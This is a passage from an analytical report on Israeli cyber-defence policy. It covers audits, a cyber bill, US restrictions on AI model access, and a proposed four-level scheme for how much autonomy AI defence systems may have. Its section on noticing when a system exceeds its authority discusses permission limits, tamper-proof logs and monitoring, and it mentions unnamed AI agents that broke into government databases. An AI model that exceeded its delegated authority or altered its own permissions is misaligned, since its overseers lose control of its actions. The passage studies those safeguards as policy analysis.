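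The directorate had begun a national plan for post-quantum encryption before the American warning. Karadi is now preparing an immediate action plan for critical infrastructure, ministries and essential organisations, with recommendations for everyone else. The announcement set no binding timetable and told organisations to follow later guidance from the directorate. In the meantime they can start listing where they use encryption, which is one of the slower parts of switching to the new encryption. The map of systems that Karadi recommended in the spring would be a good basis for that list.

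### The intervention unit and the laboratory

On 10 September 2026, at the industry meeting where Zarok gave his figures on the speed of AI attacks, Karadi announced that the directorate also plans to set up a special national intervention unit for major cyber incidents and a national laboratory where government, industry and universities would work together on AI, cloud computing and quantum technology. The report by Israel National News gives no budget, staff numbers or opening date for either.

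An intervention unit would be most useful when one important organisation is in serious trouble. The unit would quickly run out of people if AI agents attacked hundreds of organisations at once, which is the danger Karadi talks about most. He seems to recognise this, since he told the meeting that no single body could defend Israel and that a national incident would require the whole industry.

The state could prepare for that now. The State Comptroller of Israel found that the directorate and the government's digital agency had not pushed for a central contract with companies that respond to cyber incidents. With such a contract, a hospital would not have to negotiate prices and terms during an attack. The comptroller also found that the directorate had not updated its national cyber crisis plan for many years, and that the plan did not specify each agency's powers. A new unit will need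 to know who has which powers before its first emergency.

### Who has to follow the advice

Karadi's letter was only advice. The directorate could make the same measures compulsory for the critical infrastructure it supervises under a 1998 security law, but not for the letter's other readers. Even its professional guidance to the ministries' cyber units isn't binding, and the directorate has no power to check whether they follow it.

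A separate audit in May 2026 found that guidelines the directorate wrote after 7 October never reached some emergency bodies, according to Ynetnews' *State comptroller*. The Jerusalem Post reports that the same audit found the police had gone some eight years without a penetration test (a trial break-in) of their remote-work system before running one in early 2025.

Ordinary businesses do have some binding duties, but they come from another agency. The Privacy Protection Authority can enforce security rules on anyone who holds a database of personal information, and the Knesset strengthened the authority's powers in August 2024. Those rules protect customer records but not industrial equipment such as water pump controllers.

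The Comptroller's June 2026 audit gives some idea of what organisations do when advice is voluntary. The auditors questioned 21 important organisations, including ministries, local authorities and universities, about their readiness before the war. Many fell short on measures that Karadi's letter later recommended.

| Advice in the letter | Findings among the 21 organisations |
|---|---|
| Management discusses cyber risk | Eight chief executives lacked the information they needed to understand their organisation's readiness |
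| Map systems and risks | 18 had gaps in their analysis of threats and risks |
| Prepare for emergencies | 20 had at least one gap in planning for incidents, and four had no response team, in-house or hired |
| Hold exercises | 55% had gaps in presenting the lessons to the chief executive |
| Plan for continuity | 52% had gaps in presenting a recovery plan to the chief executive |

In January 2026 the directorate objected to this part of the audit. It argued that 21 very different organisations were not a representative sample, and that the auditors had ignored compensating controls (protections that make up for a missing one). The Comptroller replied that the directorate's own 2023 survey of essential organisations had left out such controls too.

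The directorate is right about the sample. The auditors say it was not representative, so the percentages can't be applied to the whole economy. The figures also cover the period before October 2023, so they don't measure how organisations responded to the 2026 letter. But it is hard to see what other protection would make up for having no response team.

The audit's findings about the state don't depend on the sample. The directorate and the national emergency authority held no national cyber exercise for six years before the war. No ministers took part in the exercises of 2018, 2024 and 2025. From 2020 to June 2025 the directorate did not send the prime minister the required twice-yearly reports on protecting critical systems. The security cabinet held only one meeting specifically on cyber defence between 2013 and June 2025. The government had thus neglected the kind of management discussion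 that Karadi later asked every company to hold.

The Comptroller's main criticism was that the state had failed for more than a decade to pass a cyber law. In January 2024 Netanyahu told officials to submit a bill within three months, but the ministries were still arguing about it in June 2025. During the war the directorate relied on a temporary law that let it give binding instructions during serious attacks, but only to digital service and hosting companies. It used this power in several cases. By the time of the audit, the Knesset had extended the temporary law to November 2025.

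The permanent bill passed its first reading on 8 June 2026 with no votes against. The Jerusalem Post's *National Cyber Defense Bill passes first reading during war with Iran* reports that it would set minimum standards for essential organisations and digital service providers, make them report significant attacks and let the state give them orders during severe ones. When the audit came out the next day, the directorate replied that the law would better protect these organisations and make ministries better able to lead cyber defence in their sectors.

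The economic case for the bill is good. The directorate estimates that cyberattacks cost Israel 12 billion shekels a year, and an organisation that neglects its security leaves its patients or customers to bear some of the harm from an attack. The bill's weak point is enforcement, which it leaves to the cyber units in the ministries. The Comptroller found significant weakness in some of these units, though three stood out for good work. If the government doesn't strengthen the weak units first, the standards may be compulsory but not enforced.

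The bill still needs two more readings. Before the June vote, Karadi said that the war with Iran had delayed the bill and that it would probably not become law before 2027. The Knesset voted to dissolve itself in July, as The Jerusalem Post's *Knesset dissolution bill passes after 62-0 vote* reports. Israeli law lets a new government ask the Knesset to resume work on a bill that has passed its first reading. Gadi Eisenkot may soon have that choice. He has told the president that he has formed a government, according to a Globes headline of 7 December.

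## The October 2026 proposal on AI autonomy and the directorate's place in AI policy

On the evening of 7 October 2026, Karadi sent a strategic document to national leaders and heads of cyber defence agencies around the world, asking them to decide now how much autonomy to give AI systems. That spring he had told Israeli organisations to meet machine attacks with machine defence, because the fight was moving "from a human pace to a machine pace", as CTech quoted him. The October document addresses a problem with that advice, which is that such fast defence systems will sometimes have to act before anyone can approve what they do.

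Israel National News reports that Karadi expects cyber defence systems to make decisions too quickly for people to be involved in every action. He mentioned cases of AI agents breaking into government databases and of companies losing control of what happened, but the article does not identify any of them. He also described a trade-off in which giving a system more independence makes it harder for people to understand its decisions, stop it in time and work out who is responsible for a mistake.

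Israeli commentators interpreted the warning in two ways. People & Computers (2026), a technology news site, ran the headline "We are on the way to losing control of AI". Three weeks later the same site published Kirill Gelfand's (2026) column *What may we delegate to a machine, and who will notice when it exceeds its authority*. Gelfand wrote that Karadi's central concern was the authority people give the models rather than the models' capabilities. Gelfand's is the better reading, because the proposal is a scheme for granting permissions and would do little by itself to restrain a system that ignored them.

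### The four levels

Karadi wants each country to balance innovation, security and human control. To do so, he suggests sorting the actions of AI systems into four levels:

1. Actions that people can hand over to the system completely.
2. Actions that the system may take only within limits set in advance.
3. Decisions that need a human's approval.
4. Actions with irreversible national consequences, which no autonomous system may decide on at all.

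He calls the last level "non-delegable sovereign authority". A human makes the decision at both this level and the third, and the difference is probably whether a government can later hand the decision to a system. If a system proves reliable, a government could move an action from the third level to the second, where the system acts alone within limits. An action at the fourth level would stay with humans however good the system became.

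### A suspected attack on a hospital

Karadi's example of the problem is an autonomous defence system that detects a zero-day attack and has seconds to decide whether to isolate part of the infrastructure. The right decision may stop the attack, but a wrong one may shut down a vital network, such as one that serves a hospital or the power supply.

Israel National News does not report which level he would choose for this decision. The table shows how all four levels would apply at a hospital, using invented details.

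| Level | What the system may do | Cost of a false alarm | Cost if the attack is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Full delegation | Disconnect the whole hospital at once | Doctors lose access to records and test results, perhaps for hours | Low if the system recognises the attack, but nobody is checking if it doesn't |
| 2. Preset limits | Disconnect office computers for ten minutes, but never intensive care | A short interruption to administration | The intruder may already be in machines the system can't touch |
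| 3. Human approval | Recommend disconnection to a duty manager | A few wasted minutes | The attack spreads while the manager decides |
| 4. Non-delegable authority | Give information to senior officials | Little, unless the officials make the same mistake | The attack spreads until someone reaches the officials |

Whether the system should isolate the hospital depends on how likely the alarm is to be real and how much harm each mistake would do. Let *F* be the harm from isolating the hospital on a false alarm, *M* the extra harm from leaving a real attack alone, and *p* the probability that an alarm is real. Isolation does less harm on average when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, which is the same as *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*). If *M* is nine times *F*, the system should isolate the hospital whenever the chance of a real attack is above 10%.

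Even a good detector could fail to meet this seemingly low standard. Nobody has seen a zero-day flaw before, so the system has to infer the attack from unusual behaviour, which hospital networks often produce for innocent reasons. Suppose the system examines 100,000 unusual events a year, ten of which are real attacks. It catches all ten and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest. It will raise about 110 alarms, of which only 9% will be real. A system that classified 99.9% of events correctly would therefore do more harm than good if it shut down the hospital at every alarm.

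This is a good argument for the second level. If disconnecting only the office computers does a tenth of the harm and still stops the attack, the threshold for acting falls from 10% to about 1%, and the system should act on every alarm. The argument is weakest in assuming that the smaller step still stops the attack.

The power supply is a harder case, because disconnecting a power station's controls might black out the same homes the attacker was targeting. If a false alarm is as harmful as a missed attack, the system should disconnect the controls only when an attack is more than 50% likely.

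Full delegation also gives attackers a new option. A hacker who knows that the system disconnects a hospital when it detects suspicious traffic can cut the hospital off by generating that traffic, without breaking into anything important.

A hospital can ease the dilemma by preparing to work offline, as Karadi's spring letter advised. If the wards can run for a day without a network, a false alarm does much less harm, and the hospital can use a system that responds more readily to suspected attacks.

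### Who decides the level

Karadi wants governments to set the boundaries in advance. That works well for actions whose effects are always similar, such as blocking a suspicious email, but less well for isolating systems, because the same command can be harmless or deadly depending on what the network is doing at the time. For example, disconnecting a server that handles parking payments does little harm, but it could endanger patients if someone has moved the drug records onto that server since the boundaries were set.

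If the level of autonomy depends on an action's consequences, the AI system would have to predict them, because nothing else could do so within seconds. It would then be deciding how much authority it had. An alternative is to assign levels to particular machines beforehand, so that the system may disconnect anything on one list and nothing on another. Organisations would have to update these lists constantly, and the gaps in risk analysis that the State Comptroller found suggest that many would struggle to do so.

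Many small actions can also add up to a large one. If 30 hospitals use the same defence system, and each copy may disconnect its own hospital for ten minutes, a faulty update could make them all do so at once. Every copy would have stayed within its limits, but the country would have lost most of its hospital networks, a result that surely belongs at a higher level. Karadi's story about the million robots, which he told a month later, is about this kind of failure. A cap on how many hospitals can disconnect at once would help, but enforcing it would require a live national picture, which the Cyber Dome was supposed to provide.

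The definition of the fourth level is also a problem. It covers actions that are both national and irreversible, and Karadi's own examples fit it badly. Shutting down one hospital may kill a patient, but the action isn't national. Shutting down the grid is national, but engineers can usually restore power. The clearest candidate is a counterattack on another country, which could start a war. In Israel that decision belongs to the army, the intelligence services and the government, so the strictest part of Karadi's proposal may apply mostly to decisions outside his own agency.

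A ban on autonomous action protects the public from a machine's mistakes, but waiting for a minister during a real attack can also cause irreversible harm. A government that puts a decision at the fourth level therefore has to make sure that someone with authority is reachable at any hour. Ministers' absence from Israel's national cyber exercises raises doubts about whether Israel could do this.

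### Approval in seconds

A manager who is on duty and knows what to do can approve a response within 29 minutes, CrowdStrike's average breakout time for criminals, but not within the record of 27 seconds. Karadi's premise is therefore correct for the fastest attacks. He said that humans cannot take part in *every* action, which leaves room for them in many.

A short deadline can also make approval meaningless, a problem armies already face. An essay in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes a commander who has 90 seconds to decide on target recommendations from an AI system. The commander is responsible for the recommendations but neither built nor reviewed the system and cannot fully audit it. A duty manager at a hospital would have less training for this, and possibly less time. Most people in that position would learn to approve every request, or to refuse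 whenever disconnection looked frightening, so they would be there to take the blame but would exercise very little judgement.

One option is to let the system act before a person approves. It could isolate part of the network for ten minutes, then reconnect it unless a person agreed to extend the isolation. The person would have time to think, and a mistaken isolation would end automatically. In Karadi's terms, this combines the second and third levels. It suits laptops and office servers much better than a network where even ten minutes offline could kill someone.

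The other solution is for people to make the decision before an attack. A hospital's managers, doctors and engineers could agree in advance which conditions justify disconnection, then test the rules in an exercise. They would still have meaningful control, but only over situations they had foreseen, and a zero-day attack is by definition partly unforeseen.

Attackers can let their agents act without any of these limits, which could push defenders to give their own AI more authority than they would like. But defenders who trust their AI too much risk harming their own country's patients and electricity customers, so matching the attackers' recklessness makes little sense.

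### Noticing when a system exceeds its authority

Gelfand's title asks who will notice when a machine goes beyond what people have delegated to it. The short Israel National News article mentions that responsibility is difficult to determine, but it mentions no inspector, reporting duty or rule for assigning blame. The document itself may well contain more detail.

The best protection is to make most violations impossible, so that nobody has to notice them in time. If the defence system's account has no permission to disconnect intensive care, a mistaken or hijacked system can't do it, provided it can't change its own permissions. The 2023 guidelines that the directorate co-signed similarly advise putting safeguards outside the model. Defence software often has very broad powers over a network, so engineers would have to remove some of them.

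They would still need to detect subtler violations, such as when a system stays within its permissions but uses them for the wrong purpose. That takes a record of every action, stored where the system can't edit it, and a separate team or program to check it. A second AI could check the record at machine speed, but it might make the same mistakes if it used the same model. The directorate would need to improve its own record-keeping, since its wartime incident records have gaps.

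A law or contract could assign responsibility before an accident, which is easier than assigning it afterward. If a system wrongly shuts down a hospital, the hospital can blame the supplier, the supplier can blame the hospital's settings, and both can blame the government that chose the level of autonomy. Without a law or contract, each of them spends least by assuming that one of the others will pay.

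### When a supplier becomes a national risk

Karadi told leaders that they need to decide "where dependence is acceptable" when they rely on outside suppliers and infrastructure. He had recent experience of the problem. In May 2026 he went to Washington to meet the FBI, CISA, US Cyber Command and companies, seeking access to models such as Mythos so that the directorate could scan Israeli government bodies for flaws. "I haven't succeeded in it now, but hopefully I will," he told Nextgov. He declined to name the companies he was talking to.

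A few weeks later, on 12 June, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The government did not publish the order at the time, so *Export Controls for AI Models*, an analysis by the Israeli law firm Barnea Jaffa Lande, relies on Anthropic's statement and press reports. According to Anthropic, the government was concerned about the models' ability to find flaws in software, which is what Karadi wanted to use Mythos for.

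The order led Anthropic to shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Under the American legal doctrine of "deemed export", giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Anthropic therefore had to block a French engineer in California as well as a user in Paris, but it had no reliable way to check every user's citizenship in real time.

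*The Battle over Access to Artificial Intelligence*, a 1 July paper for the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS) in Tel Aviv, reports that the US government soon restored access to Mythos 5 for a small number of critical infrastructure organisations in the United States, while Fable 5 remained restricted (Lorber, 2026). The government had also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a limited group of partners that the government approved. OpenAI had agreed, calling the measure temporary. No federal law explicitly covered such restrictions on foreign users, and lawyers disputed the government's powers.

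The speed of the order matters to defenders as much as its duration. A hospital that had followed Karadi's advice and built its automatic defences on Fable 5 would have lost them on 12 June with little chance to prepare, while an attacker using a downloaded model would have lost nothing. Csernatoni and Pawlak point out that a single government can abruptly change who has access to these models, whatever their developers want.

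Lorber argues that countries used to worry about "data sovereignty", meaning where their data is and who controls it, and now need to worry about "access sovereignty", meaning reliable use of the best models. She recommends that Israel reach an arrangement with the American government and AI companies, build more computing power at home, develop its own models for areas such as defence and the Hebrew language, set up a permanent body to track dependence on AI, and help write international rules. She considers complete independence unrealistic and undesirable for Israel.

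The American arrangement would be the most valuable of these if it held, because Israel cannot soon build anything that matches the best American models. But the US government would still control Israel's access. Being an ally did not help much in the first weeks of the June order. The order covered foreign nationals in general, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the first reported exemption went to organisations in the United States. Israel would therefore still need a fallback that it could run on its own computers.

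Barnea Jaffa Lande similarly advises individual companies to be ready to switch quickly to another supplier or an open model, and to check their contracts, which often protect the supplier when a government order stops the service. The firm also warns that if the United States restores access with conditions, Israeli companies may have to keep the models away from employees who are citizens of restricted countries. That would burden companies with foreign staff or development centres abroad.

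An open model is a good fallback because nobody can switch off a copy that is already on the hospital's own server. But open models are some months behind the best closed ones, and some of the strongest, such as Kimi K3, are Chinese. An Israeli hospital might reasonably hesitate to give a Chinese model control over its network, even if the model ran offline.

These cases suggest a test for Karadi's question. Dependence becomes a national risk when an outsider can withdraw something that an essential service needs, and the service would fail before it could switch to a substitute. A ministry would only be inconvenienced if it lost the AI it uses to draft letters, but a power company would face an emergency if it lost the AI that decides which parts of its network to isolate and its engineers could not do the job by hand. The permanent body that Lorber recommends could apply a test like this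 across the economy, starting with the power, water and health systems.

### Who makes AI policy in Israel

Erez Askal has made a similar argument about suppliers. He heads the National AI Directorate, which is separate from Karadi's, and like Portnoy he once led Unit 9900. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel faces sovereignty threat from foreign AI control, AI chief warns* reports his prediction on 9 November 2026 that countries without a plan would lose large parts of their sovereignty to foreign companies within five to seven years. He expects AI to run electricity, water and healthcare, and wants Israel to build its own AI and data centres while still working with the big foreign producers.

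Netanyahu appointed him on 12 October 2025 as the country's first AI chief, to work alongside Karadi. He began with 120 million shekels, mostly for 2026, and 20 posts. From 2027 the plan gave the new directorate 13 million shekels a year for salaries and running costs, which is enough to coordinate policy but far too little to pay for a frontier model. Larger investments would have to come through programmes such as the one the government approved in June 2026, which Lorber says covers computing infrastructure, research, training and public services.

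Askal's directorate also intends to pursue regulation without stifling innovation, a field two ministries already worked on. In December 2023 the Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology and the Ministry of Justice published Israel's policy on AI regulation and ethics. They rejected a single broad AI law and chose to let existing regulators handle AI in their own sectors, preferably with flexible tools such as voluntary standards. They also listed human oversight and accountability among the problems regulators should address, nearly three years before Karadi's document. The Israel Innovation Authority (2026), which supports the technology industry, has its own strategy for keeping Israeli high-tech among the leaders in AI and also calls for government action on infrastructure, skilled workers and regulation.

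Karadi's directorate has a narrower formal role, limited to cyber security. It can deal with AI that attackers or defenders use, or that someone might tamper with, but it has no general authority over how a bank uses AI to approve loans or how a hospital uses it to read scans. It could probably apply the four levels to the critical infrastructure organisations it supervises by adding them to the controls on which it already grades those organisations. Elsewhere it could only recommend them, at least until the Knesset passes the cyber law.

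The Jerusalem Post attributes the good cooperation between the two directorates partly to the two men, who have known each other since their years in intelligence and work together "with no ego". Their rapport is useful, but it is a fragile basis for dividing responsibility because a new government could replace either of them.

The division is unclear in the hospital's case. An autonomous system that can disconnect the hospital's network is a cyber defence tool, so it falls under Karadi. It is also an AI system in an essential service, which is Askal's concern, and under the 2023 policy the Health Ministry would be the natural regulator because patients bear the risk. All three have a reasonable claim to choose the level, but the hospital needs a single decision before it switches the system on.
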